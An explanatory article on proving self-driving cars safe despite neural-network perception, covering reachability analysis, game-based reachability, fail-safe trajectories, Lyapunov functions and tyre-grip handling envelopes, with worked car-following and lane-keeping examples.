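# Proving autonomous driving safe when perception is learned: reachability analysis, Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

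## What does it mean to prove that a self-driving car is safe?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and works its own steering, throttle and brakes. Its makers can argue that it is safe in broadly two ways. They can drive it, on the road or in simulation, and count what goes wrong, or they can write equations for how it moves and prove that, under stated assumptions, it never collides or leaves its lane. The methods for such proofs come from control theory, the study of machines that use feedback to correct their own behaviour. They work well for machines with simple sensors whose errors engineers can bound. A self-driving car relies instead on neural networks to turn camera images, or the laser range measurements of a lidar, into distances and lane positions, and these networks have no guaranteed limit on their errors.

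### The closed loop

Call the car whose safety is in question the ego vehicle. Its state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: position, speed, heading, the gap to the car ahead. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, put the whole system into one equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost function, h, is perception, which consists of the sensors and the software that interprets them. It takes the true state x(t) and the environment e (light, rain, fog) and produces an observation, for example "the car ahead is 31 metres away". The controller g receives only that observation and computes throttle, brake and steering. The motion model f takes the current state and those commands and gives the state one time step later. The cycle then repeats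 from the new state, which is why engineers call it a closed loop.

In this loop, each perception error can affect the next. An error moves the car a little, so the camera sees a slightly different scene, in which the next error may be larger or smaller. Small errors can push the car out of its lane if they are always in the same direction, while larger errors that alternate in direction may do no harm. So the average accuracy of h on a fixed set of images doesn't establish whether the car is safe.

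The equation has no term for other drivers, so a proof about traffic has to add one. This is usually another input to f that can take any value within some range, such as any braking rate the car ahead can reach.

Miao and colleagues studied a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance using two well-known networks, LaneNet and Yolo. For lane keeping, h outputs the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the car and the centre of its lane. *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection* (2018) introduced LaneNet, which processes a camera image in two branches. One branch marks which pixels belong to a lane line. The other gives each pixel a list of numbers, chosen so that pixels of the same line get similar lists, and a clustering step uses these lists to group the pixels by line. The software then fits a curve through each group and calculates the cross-track error from the curves.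 This number is the only information about the road that the lane-keeping controller receives.

This car uses Yolo, an object detector, to estimate the distance to the vehicle in front. Detectors that work in three dimensions give more information. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines their output as a list of boxes, each with a centre, a length, width and height, an orientation, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a score. The driving model in *Foundation4D* (2026) adds each object's velocity along the ground, distinguishes 12 classes, from heavy trucks to strollers and animals, and covers an area of 258 by 216 metres around the vehicle. The score rates how confident the network is in a detection, but none of the output is a bound on the error, such as the number of metres by which a box might be off.

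### Safety as a claim about every case

To turn "safe" into something provable, one first lists the states that must never occur. Miao and colleagues call this the unsafe set. In their lane-keeping example it contains every state in which the cross-track error reaches half the lane width. (This is a generous choice. The cross-track error concerns the middle of the car, so by the time it reaches half a lane width, half the car is already over the line. A stricter unsafe set would subtract half the car's width, as the lane-keeping example below does.)

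We then fix a set of allowed starting states, X₀, and a set of allowed environments, E′. A state is reachable if the equation can generate it from some start in X₀ in some environment in E′. The system is safe if no reachable state is in the unsafe set.

This definition does not involve probability, so a single bad start in a single permitted environment is enough to refute a claim of safety, however rare the combination. The definition does not cover starts outside X₀ or environments outside E′. It also assumes that e stays the same throughout a drive, so a car that goes from sunshine into a tunnel needs a version in which e can change.

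The car industry comes closest to specifying what belongs in E′ with the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds in which a driving system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the standard that also defines the levels of driving automation, and notes that the restrictions may concern place, time of day, or whether certain road features are present. The entry *operational design domain* in the ISO 14812 vocabulary gives the example of a system meant only for access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Under ISO 34503, the *Road Vehicles* standard for specifying such domains, a car at level 5, the highest level of automation, has an unlimited domain, so a proof that it is safe would have to cover every environment.

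An operational design domain matches E′ only loosely, though, because it uses phrases such as "fair weather", while a proof needs a set. Miao and colleagues leave it to experts to name the environmental factors that affect perception most. If the experts forget one, such as low sun on a wet road, the proof is still formally valid, even though the car will encounter that condition.

### Why not just test?

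Most of the evidence developers offer today comes from testing. The UN rules for driverless vehicles that a standards forum approved in June 2026 call for simulation, track tests and real-world trials from manufacturers, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The usual argument that testing can't be enough is that it would take too much driving. Pek, Koschi and Althoff (2019), in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, quote an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive 440 million km to show with 95% confidence that it performs better than human drivers.

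The number goes back to a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, where Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give it as 275 million miles. The calculation is short. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving car is exactly that dangerous. Its chance of getting through any one mile without a death is then R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of getting through n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times. For a car that has driven n miles without a death to count as at least that safe, with 95% confidence, this chance must have fallen to 5%, which gives

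n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This estimate assumes that nobody dies in all those miles, that every mile carries the same risk independently of the others, that the software doesn't change, and that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Even then, it shows only that the death rate is no higher than the human one, which is a weaker conclusion than Pek and colleagues state. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles to show that a car is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The human death rate also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

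In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one contributor agreed with the safety engineer Phil Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume nothing changes, but defended such calculations as a best case for checking overconfident claims. The contributor also objected that the calculations ignore everything engineers know about a car before it first goes on the road. Both points seem right. The 275 million miles are the minimum for an argument that rests on mileage alone.

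Road evidence has since grown to about that size. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. This is strong evidence on injuries, which are far more common than deaths and so take far fewer miles to measure. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its figures also combine many software releases and come from cities with little or no snow.

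Testing can show that a fleet does well on average on the roads where it has been driving, but the definition of safety above covers every case, and no amount of driving can test every case. Pek and colleagues estimate that there are 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, based on describing a scene with ten other road users and five lanes in 63 variables, each with 20 possible values. The figure should be read loosely, because a great many of these situations are nearly identical or plainly harmless, but it does show that testing them one at a time is impractical. Simulation is cheaper than driving and can stage rare events at will, but the simulated world may not match the real one closely enough. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, conclude that neither road tests nor simulation can exhaust the scenarios of even a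 small operational design domain.

A proof avoids the counting problem because it handles whole sets of states at once. One argument can cover every gap between 30 and 40 metres, including values that no test would hit exactly. However, when Zhao and colleagues compared the three approaches, they rated the models behind formal proofs as the least realistic, below simulation and well below road testing. A theorem about f, g and h applies to an actual car only as far as the three functions, and the bounds on their errors, describe that car correctly.

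### Three kinds of guarantee

Control theory has three main tools for such proofs, each giving a different guarantee. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the car can reach within a fixed time, typically a few seconds, under any allowed disturbances and errors. If no state in the set is unsafe, the car is safe for that long. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that decreases along every motion of the car. It defines a region from which the controller is sure to recover, for instance by returning to the lane centre after a gust of wind. An invariant set is a set of states that the car never leaves once it is inside. If all of those states are safe, a car that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely.

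Engineers can verify a car's safety before it is sold or while it drives. A check before deployment has to cover everything that the operational design domain allows, and Pek and colleagues argue that this is hopeless for road traffic because nobody knows the surroundings in advance. They propose that the car instead check each planned manoeuvre against the traffic around it as it drives. Each check then covers only one scene and a few seconds, but it has to finish quickly. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Verification* reports a reachability method that runs faster than real time, so the car can check a manoeuvre before completing it.

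However, a safety check done on the road relies more on perception than one done before deployment. An engineer chooses the starting states X₀ before deployment, but on the road they come from the sensors, and the calculation covers only the obstacles that perception has reported.

### Two cases with numbers

The following two cases leave out most of what happens on a road, so they are simple enough to work through by hand. They treat time as continuous, whereas the loop equation uses discrete time steps.

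The first is car-following. The ego vehicle and the car ahead of it, the lead car, both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight lane. The lead car may brake at any moment, at any rate up to 8 m/s², the limit on acceleration that Pek and colleagues set for other vehicles in their experiments. The ego vehicle starts braking 0.5 seconds after the lead car does, and brakes at 6 m/s². The state consists of the gap between the cars and their two speeds, and it is unsafe if the gap is zero. The problem is to find how large the initial gap must be so that no permitted braking by the lead car causes a collision, and how much larger it must be if perception may misjudge the gap.

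The second is lane-keeping. A car 1.8 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide. When it is centred it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Let e now stand for the lateral error, the sideways distance of the car from the lane centre in metres (the environment, which had this letter in the loop equation, no longer needs it here). Write e' for the sideways speed and e'' for the sideways acceleration, with time in seconds. The car obeys

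e'' = −(e + w) − 2e'

where w is the perception error. The lane detector reports e + w instead of e, and the controller steers against the reported offset, harder the larger it is. The term −2e' acts like a shock absorber and keeps the car from swinging back and forth across the lane. For simplicity the controller knows the sideways speed exactly, so that only the position can be wrong. As long as the car points along the lane, a state is unsafe when e reaches 0.85 metres to either side. Fog, glare and worn paint all enter through w, which may change from moment to moment. The proof has to establish how large w may become, and from which starting positions and sideways speeds, before a wheel can cross the line.

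## How does reachability analysis check a manoeuvre before the car drives it?

A car about to change lanes has a plan that specifies its position, heading and speed at each moment of the next few seconds. Wind, potholes and sensor noise push the car off its intended path, and other road users may move into that path. Reachability analysis accounts for both by computing two sets for every short interval of the plan. The first contains every place the car could occupy, and the second contains every place other road users could occupy. If the two sets don't overlap in any interval, no collision can happen as long as the assumptions hold.

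*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes an algorithm that checks a manoeuvre faster than the car drives it. Computing the ego vehicle's reachable set requires a detailed model, but the vehicle stays close to a known plan. A crude model is enough for the reachable sets of other vehicles, because what their drivers intend is far more uncertain than how their cars respond.

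### The set around the planned path

The model treats the ego vehicle as a "bicycle", with one front wheel and one rear wheel, and ignores the body's roll and pitch. Its state x has seven numbers: two for position, the heading, the rate at which the heading changes, the speed, the angle of the front wheel, and the slip angle between where the car points and where it actually moves. A controller compares the state with the plan and corrects steering and speed. For a given plan, the equation x' = f(x, u) describes the motion of the car under this controller, where u stands for everything unpredictable, such as gusts, rough tarmac and sensor noise. u can vary in any way over time as long as it stays within fixed limits.

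This equation is nonlinear. The sideways speed, for instance, is the car's speed multiplied by the sine of its direction of travel. It is hard to push a whole set of states through a nonlinear equation and easy to push one through a linear equation, so every 0.01 seconds the algorithm replaces f by its tangent at a point (x*, u*) close to where the car should be:

x' = f(x*, u*) + A(x − x*) + B(u − u*) + error

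The matrices A and B contain the slopes of f at that point. The algorithm must also bound the error term, because the guarantee would fail without it. Taylor's theorem expresses the error through the second derivatives of f at some unknown nearby point. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with lower and upper limits instead of single numbers, then bounds the error over all the possible points. For example, suppose a car moves at exactly 7.5 m/s in a direction within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the lane. At 0.1 radians, the linear approximation gives a sideways speed of 0.750 m/s, while the true value is 0.749 m/s. Taylor's theorem bounds the error at about 0.004 m/s, and the algorithm treats this as one more disturbance.

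The error bound depends on how far the car may stray from x*, which is what the algorithm is trying to compute. Althoff and Dolan handle this circularity by guessing the error set. They take the set from the previous step, enlarge it by a factor (1.8 in their tests), compute the reachable set with that guess, and then check that the resulting errors fit inside the guessed set. If they don't, the algorithm stops and rejects the plan as unsafe. The plan may still be harmless, since a rejection means only that the proof failed.

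The sets also need a form that a computer can handle quickly. The algorithm uses zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each α between −1 and 1.

In a plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon, provided no two are parallel. To apply a linear equation to a zonotope, one multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix. To add a second zonotope, such as the one for disturbances, one adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators.

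Suppose the ego vehicle in the car-following example measures the lead car's position to within 2 metres and its speed to within 1 m/s. If we write position first and speed second, the generators are (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the lead car then holds its speed for one second, an extra 1 m/s of speed adds a metre of distance, so the second generator becomes (1, 1) and the first stays the same. The possible positions now extend 2 + 1 = 3 metres to either side of the centre, so their span has grown from 4 metres to 6. After two seconds it is 8 metres.

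For the ego vehicle, the algorithm computes where the zonotope will be at the end of each 0.01-second interval, then takes the convex hull of the old and new sets, which is the smallest set without dents that contains both. It enlarges the hull to allow for curved motion during the interval, disturbances and the linearisation error. The number of generators grows with these steps, so the algorithm regularly replaces the list with a shorter one that describes a slightly larger set. The result is an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set.

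The last step is to account for the car's size. The algorithm encloses the possible positions in a rectangle along the planned direction and enlarges it by the car's length and width, plus a little for the uncertain heading. Althoff and Dolan point out that a car can drift more than a metre off its plan in an evasive manoeuvre, while a margin of less than a metre can be enough to stop it from creeping through a narrow gap between parked cars. A fixed margin around the planned path would be much simpler, but it could not suit both situations.

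### Where everyone else could be

The analysis models each other vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction up to a limit a. After t seconds, every position the vehicle can reach lies within a circle of radius ½at², centred on where it would be if it had kept its velocity.

In the car-following example, the lead car drives at 20 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second it is within 4 metres of the point 20 metres ahead of its start, a span of 8 metres. After two seconds it is within 16 metres of the point 40 metres ahead, a span of 32 metres. The starting errors of ±2 metres and ±1 m/s add the 6 and 8 metres calculated above, for totals of 14 and 40 metres. Only the near end of the span matters for an ego vehicle behind, and the starting errors bring that end 3 metres closer after one second and 4 metres closer after two.

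A full circle would soon cover the oncoming lane and the pavement, so Althoff and Dolan shrink it using rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic: vehicles don't reverse along a lane, don't leave the road or enter a lane meant for the opposite direction, and don't accelerate beyond a set speed. That speed can be above the legal limit, and was 20% above it in their tests. If the limit in our example is 20 m/s, the lead car can then reach at most 24 m/s. The farthest point it can reach in two seconds falls from 56 to 47 metres, and the span, without starting errors, falls from 32 to 23 metres.

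Leaving out a rule can only make the predicted occupied space larger, so an incomplete rulebook makes the car more cautious without invalidating the proof. It is more serious if a road user breaks a rule that the calculation relied on. Once the sensors detect the violation, the algorithm drops that rule for that road user. For example, if a car's reversing lights come on, the prediction from then on includes driving backwards.

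The resulting guarantee is called legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle doesn't cause a collision as long as everyone else obeys the rules in the model. It can still be hit, since a car stuck in a traffic jam can't avoid a collision from behind. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, contrasts this with passive safety, which requires only that the ego vehicle be standing still when a collision happens. Passive safety may be enough for a small robot, but it would let a car stop suddenly in front of traffic that has no room to brake. Koschi also extends the prediction to hidden road users by placing "phantom" vehicles and pedestrians at the edges of the sensors' view.

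Legal safety is weakest when another road user first breaks a rule. The earlier prediction didn't include that movement, so the proof based on it no longer applies, and the car has to look for a new safe manoeuvre in the time and space left.

### Twenty-seven lane changes in Pittsburgh

Althoff and Dolan tested the algorithm on a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had modified for automated driving. The car made a double lane change, as if to pass an obstacle and return to its lane. It drove the manoeuvre 27 times at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. A laptop took 4.2 seconds to compute the ego vehicle's reachable set for a 7.5-second manoeuvre, and a few hundredths of a second to compute the sets for other vehicles.

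The car got its position from GPS and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The obstacle and the other vehicles were simulated, because a failure could otherwise have caused a real crash. No camera or lidar had to detect anything, and the proof assumes that the sensors detect all relevant traffic.

The virtual traffic came in three versions. When an oncoming vehicle started 110 to 120 metres up the road, the plan passed the check. When it started at 85 to 95 metres, the sets overlapped, so the ego vehicle had to keep to an earlier plan and stop behind the obstacle. The third version repeated the safe case, except that the oncoming vehicle left its lane after 5.9 seconds. The algorithm dropped the lane rule for that vehicle and confirmed that the ego vehicle could stop before the other one could reach it.

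These drives showed that a laptop of the time could check an ordinary manoeuvre quickly enough, but it was too slow for emergencies. If a child steps into the street, the check has to finish within about 0.1 seconds, so Althoff and Dolan planned to store verified evasive manoeuvres in advance for such cases. They left it to later test drives to establish whether their limits on the disturbances were wide enough.

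### A plan that always ends in a stop

A plan can be free of collisions for seven seconds and still end with the car at full speed just short of a queue. Althoff and Dolan therefore accept a plan only if it continues with a manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop in a safe place. Later work calls this manoeuvre a fail-safe trajectory. Applying this requirement in every planning cycle extends, by induction, a guarantee of a few seconds to the whole drive.

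The argument starts with a parked car. It doesn't move until the software has verified a first trajectory, which consists of a short piece of the intended plan followed by a fail-safe trajectory. While the car drives the short piece, the software tries to verify the next trajectory of the same kind. If it succeeds in time, the car switches to the new one. If it fails, or if the computer crashes, the car continues along the fail-safe trajectory it already has and comes to a stop. At every moment, then, the car is on a trajectory with a verified ending. The old ending stays valid as the traffic moves on because the original prediction already contained everything the others could lawfully do in the meantime. (Whether a stopped car is really safe depends on where it stops, which is a question about invariant sets.)

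Pek, Manzinger and colleagues built a complete safety layer on this argument in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), which Koschi reprints. The layer sits between the planning software and the controller that carries out the plan, so the planner can be anything, including a neural network. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *The accident preventers* (2020), the layer looks three to six seconds ahead.

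To find a fail-safe trajectory, the layer computes a second kind of reachable set for the ego vehicle, called the drivable area, which contains the positions the car could steer to without entering space that others might occupy. The car can choose its path through this area, so one safe path is enough, whereas every state in the reachable set around a fixed plan must be safe because the car can't control which one the wind pushes it into. The layer searches the drivable area for a corridor that ends in a permitted stopping place, then fits a smooth trajectory into it.

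Pek and colleagues tested the software on city traffic they had recorded from a BMW 7 Series. A new cycle began every 0.6 seconds and took 177 milliseconds to compute on average. The other road users followed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the ego vehicle.

One recording shows a left turn across oncoming cars and a cycle lane. For about three seconds the software couldn't rule out a collision inside the junction, so the car followed its fail-safe trajectory and slowed to a stop before the junction. Once a cyclist had gone by, a new plan passed the check and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic. The researchers repeated the test with three planners, one of which ignored all other traffic, as a badly trained neural network might. Even with that planner the car followed only verified trajectories, though it braked at up to 6 m/s² and lost up to two seconds waiting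 at the junction.

In the other recording, a man looking at his phone walks off the pavement into the road. The car avoided him with all three planners. With the planner that ignored him, it averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with one of the two planners that took other traffic into account. Pek and colleagues had relaxed the pedestrian rules for this man beforehand because he was visibly inattentive. The normal rules for someone walking along a road would have assumed that he stayed within a strip at its edge. In real driving, the car's perception system would have to detect the phone and classify him as inattentive.

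The same group also tested its methods in moving cars. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports over a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series and in simulation. The driving experiments used a static obstacle and simulated vehicles and pedestrians. Koschi tested a BMW in a parking area with pedestrians. The car verified its plans as it drove and carried out only those that would avoid a collision whatever acceptable movement a pedestrian made. The prediction software also ran on public roads and handled large measurement errors and people who broke traffic rules. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who designed the method, and a hundred tests are very few compared with the mileage figures in the case for road testing.

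### Safety as a game between two cars

The methods so far check one fixed plan against everything others might do. A real driver can also respond when another car swerves. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability accounts for such responses by treating the encounter as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to avoid a collision, the other car tries to cause one, and both play perfectly.

Let z be the state of the two cars relative to each other, and let l(z) be the distance between them, which is zero or negative if they touch or overlap. The value function V(z, T) is the smallest distance that occurs within the next T seconds when the ego vehicle acts to maximise it and the other car acts to minimise it. If V is positive, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision during that time whatever the other car does. Otherwise, the other car can force a collision, and z belongs to the backward reachable set, so called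 because the calculation starts from collision states and works backwards to the states that can lead to them.

At T = 0 the value function equals l(z). From there it follows the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

∂V/∂T = min{ 0, maxᵤ min_d ∇V · f(z, u, d) }

in which u is now the ego vehicle's control action and d the other car's. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the cars move. The ego vehicle picks u to make this rate as high as it can, and the other car picks d to make it as low as it can. The outer minimum with zero keeps V from ever rising as T grows, since a longer game can only give the cars more chances to come close. In plain car-following the best moves are obvious: the lead car brakes as hard as it can, and so does the ego vehicle. Once both cars can steer, the computer has to find them.

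A computer usually solves the equation on a grid, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 values for each variable, three variables need 125,000 grid points and seven need about 780 billion. Engineers therefore use coarser grids and compute V in advance, so that the car can look up the answer on the road. Each additional road user adds variables. Checking the other cars one at a time keeps the grid small, but it can miss cases where two of them together leave no way out.

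Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On infusing reachability-based safety assurance within planning frameworks for human-robot vehicle interactions*, tested the approach with a full-size steer-by-wire car. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as when one car joins a motorway and the other leaves it. A planner proposed the ego vehicle's path. A controller running 100 times a second followed it, but allowed only actions that kept an escape manoeuvre available whatever the other car did next. The ego vehicle avoided a collision even when the other driver was careless or tried to hit it, and otherwise stayed close to the planned path. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, describe the vehicle system as seven-dimensional and consider such precise methods too slow for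 complex traffic.

### Faster sets and new planners

Fan and colleagues replace the set calculation with a neural network. They trained it to predict the reachable set at each time step from the set at the previous step, using a million examples generated with a conventional reachability tool. The network takes about 0.1 seconds per step, compared with 10 seconds for the conventional tool, and its safety results matched the tool's in all 100 random scenes with one car and all 100 with two.

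The hundredfold speedup is relative to a slow tool. In 2014, Althoff and Dolan's algorithm needed about 6 milliseconds for each 0.01-second step, although the models and step lengths differ. More importantly, the network's output is no longer an over-approximation. In the tests with one car, it covered 98.6% of the correct position set after one step and 95.1% after five. The check would miss a collision in the remaining 5%, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of wrong verdicts. The network could discard bad plans quickly, but the final check needs a method that never leaves out a reachable state.

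Reachability analysis can also check plans from an unreliable source. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a large language model reads a written description of the scene and returns a ranked list of actions, such as "decelerate" combined with "follow lane". The software translates each action into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always or eventually. "Stop", for instance, means that the speed eventually stays within 0.1 m/s of zero. The software then computes the set of states the car could reach while obeying the formula and keeping out of the space other road users are predicted to occupy. If the set becomes empty, the car cannot carry out the action safely, and the software tries the next one on the list.

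In one German street scene, a car approached a traffic light at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to drive faster. The language model GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first. The reachable set for that action became empty after 2.4 seconds because the predicted position of the car in front covered all of it. The second suggestion also failed, but the third, slowing down in the same lane, passed. When German traffic rules were added to the formula, the third suggestion failed too because the car was already too close to the one ahead, and a fail-safe trajectory had to bring the car to a stop.

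An empty set proves that an action is unsafe, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that it is safe, because the set is an over-approximation and may contain only states that no real car could reach. The long-term guarantee therefore comes from the fail-safe trajectory, which the software computes in parallel.

Lin and colleagues compared their system, SANDRA, with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, in a highway simulator. In dense traffic on four lanes, DiLu finished 53% of its runs without a collision. SANDRA finished 73% when it predicted that other cars would hold their speed, and all of them when it allowed for everything those cars could do. This is good evidence for predicting the full set of possible movements instead of a single likely path. Each check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. Checking all 12 combinations of actions without the language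 model was quicker than waiting for its reply.

### Does the check make cars too cautious?

A car that allows for everything others might do may never find a gap it can accept. Fan and colleagues criticise fast set-based methods in general for this, and Pek and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the sets can grow until they block the whole road. In our example, the lead car's possible positions spread over 40 metres within two seconds.

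Traffic rules limit the positions that the analysis assumes other vehicles could reach. Without them, as Koschi notes, a car could not even pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, since that vehicle might always swerve across. It also helps to keep the horizon short and plan again often. The check then only has to cover the first part of the intended manoeuvre and the stop that would follow. Each new measurement also shrinks the sets again. For example, the lead car's 40 metres of possible positions become 4 metres as soon as the sensors locate it to within 2 metres. A plan that fails the check now may therefore pass half a second later, before the car has had to brake.

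How well this works depends on the traffic and on the rules the check enforces. Pek found no excessive caution in tests with recorded city traffic, and in a user study of an adaptive cruise control system, passengers felt safer and more comfortable with the safety layer. In the lightest traffic simulated by Lin and colleagues, cars driven by DiLu covered 116.5 metres per completed run, and cars with the set-based check covered 113.6. When the check also enforced the traffic rules, including the legal distance to the car in front, this fell to 85.6 metres, and the car spent about a quarter of its time in emergency braking. Part of the drop occurred because the simulator started most runs with gaps that already broke the distance rule. But human drivers often break that rule too, and a car that follows it will have to brake whenever one of them cuts in.

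## How do Lyapunov functions mark out a region of stable driving?

A Lyapunov function is calculated once, in advance, and the result holds for as long as the controller runs, whereas reachability analysis must be repeated for every plan. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea in 1892. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, so one can predict where it will stop without tracing its path. To apply Lyapunov's method to another system, such as a car steering back to the centre of its lane, one looks for a quantity that behaves like the marble's energy.

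### A quantity that only falls

The controller steers towards an equilibrium, a state in which the car would remain if nothing disturbed it. In the lane-keeping example this is e = 0 and e' = 0: the car is in the middle of the lane and not moving sideways. A Lyapunov function V gives every state x a number, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. It must also fall along every motion of the car. If x' = f(x) describes the closed loop, this means that

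∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

at every state except the equilibrium. The gradient ∇V lists how steeply V rises in each direction. As in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the product is the rate at which V changes, or V' for short. To check the condition, one needs the equation of motion but not its solution.

For the lane-keeping car, one such function is

V = 1.5e² + e·e' + 0.5e'².

Engineers write this as xᵀPx, where the matrix P has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). With perfect perception, inserting the car's equation gives V' = −(e² + e'²), which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The distance from the lane centre would not work as a Lyapunov function, because it can rise before it falls. A car that starts in the centre but is drifting sideways at 1 m/s moves 0.37 metres off centre before it turns back, while V falls continuously from 0.5 to 0.2.

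The states where V equals some number c form a level set, which here is an ellipse in the plane of e and e'. Because V falls everywhere on the ellipse, a car that starts inside stays inside, and it ends up at the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the car returns to the equilibrium, and we can prove that it includes the inside of the ellipse. In most models of a car, V falls only in some states, so the proof needs a level set that encloses only those states and the equilibrium.

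Such a level set bounds a stability envelope. The envelope also proves safety if it contains no unsafe states. For any given e, the smallest value of V is e², which occurs when e' = −e. So if V is below 0.85², or about 0.72, the car is less than 0.85 metres from the centre and its wheels are inside the lane. This envelope includes a car that is 0.69 metres off centre with no sideways speed, and one in the centre that is drifting sideways at 1.2 m/s.

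### How much perception error can the lane keeper take?

Now let the lane detector report e + w instead of e. The same substitution gives

V' = −(e² + e'²) − w(e + e').

The new term can be positive, so V may rise. Suppose the perception error w is never larger than W in either direction. The new term is then at most √2·W times √(e² + e'²), so V still falls outside a circle of radius √2·W, or about 1.41W, around the equilibrium. The largest value of V on that circle is 3.41W², so the ellipse V = 3.41W² encloses the circle, and a car that starts inside the ellipse cannot leave it. Since V is at least e², the car stays within about 1.85W of the lane centre. It has 0.85 metres to spare, so the proof holds for perception errors of up to 0.46 metres.

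This is a case of input-to-state stability, a property that the mathematician Eduardo Sontag defined in 1989. It requires that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(W),

where β is the effect of the starting state, which dies away with time, and γ is a lasting effect that depends only on the size of the error and vanishes if the error does. A bounded perception error therefore leaves a bounded driving error. If the lane detector is never wrong by more than 10 cm, for example, the car ends up within about 19 cm of the centre wherever it started. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a stronger version that compares two motions of the same system. The gap between them must shrink, apart from a term that grows with the difference between their inputs. One could use it to compare a car that perceives its lane perfectly with one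 that doesn't.

The limit of 0.46 metres is much stricter than necessary. If the error is constant at W, the controller steers until the reported offset is zero, which leaves the car W off centre. A varying error can't push the car any farther if it starts in the centre at rest. A brief error moves the car to one side, and the car then returns to the centre without overshooting, so the effects of successive errors add up most when the error never changes sign. The true limit is therefore 0.85 metres, or about 0.83 if the car may start anywhere in the envelope.

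Engineers call this gap conservatism. It makes a proof reject systems that are in fact safe, such as a lane detector with errors of up to 0.6 metres in this example. Much of the gap comes from the choice of function. Consider V = 5e² + 4e·e' + 8e'² instead. It satisfies

V' = −V/2 + (8/3)w² − (3/2)(e + 4e' + (4/3)w)².

The last term is never positive, so V falls whenever it is above (16/3)W². This keeps the car within 1.09W of the centre, so the tolerated error rises to 0.78 metres. No other quadratic function does better. A real car would tolerate less error than any of these figures, because wind and steering delays also use up part of the 0.85 metres.

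### Envelopes for a car that might spin

The lane-keeping model assumes that the tyres always supply the sideways force the controller commands. Real tyres have a limit, and a car that exceeds it may spin or slide straight on. Whether it does depends mainly on its yaw rate (how fast its heading changes) and its slip angle, or sideslip (the angle between its heading and its direction of travel). J. Christian Gerdes's group at Stanford University draws safe regions in the plane of these two numbers.

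Brown, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, derive such a region from the grip of the tyres. A car turning steadily at speed U with yaw rate r needs a sideways acceleration of U·r. The tyres can provide at most μg, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s², so the yaw rate must stay below μg/U. On the asphalt of their test track μ was 0.75, which gives a limit of 0.74 radians (42 degrees) per second at 10 m/s. The rear tyres set a further limit. Their sideways force grows with the angle at which they slide, but only up to a peak, at about 10 degrees for the test car. Beyond that angle the back of the car can slide out.

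Together these limits form a parallelogram, the handling envelope. From every state inside it, some steering action keeps the car inside, so it serves a similar purpose to a level set of a Lyapunov function, though it isn't one. Beal and Gerdes (2013) prove this property in *Model Predictive Control for Vehicle Stabilization at the Limits of Handling* for an earlier controller that assists a human driver. The envelope's shape is partly a choice. *A phase portrait approach to vehicle stabilization and envelope control* instead draws the boundary along the states in which the yaw rate stops changing, at the largest steering angle that still leaves the car stable without correction.

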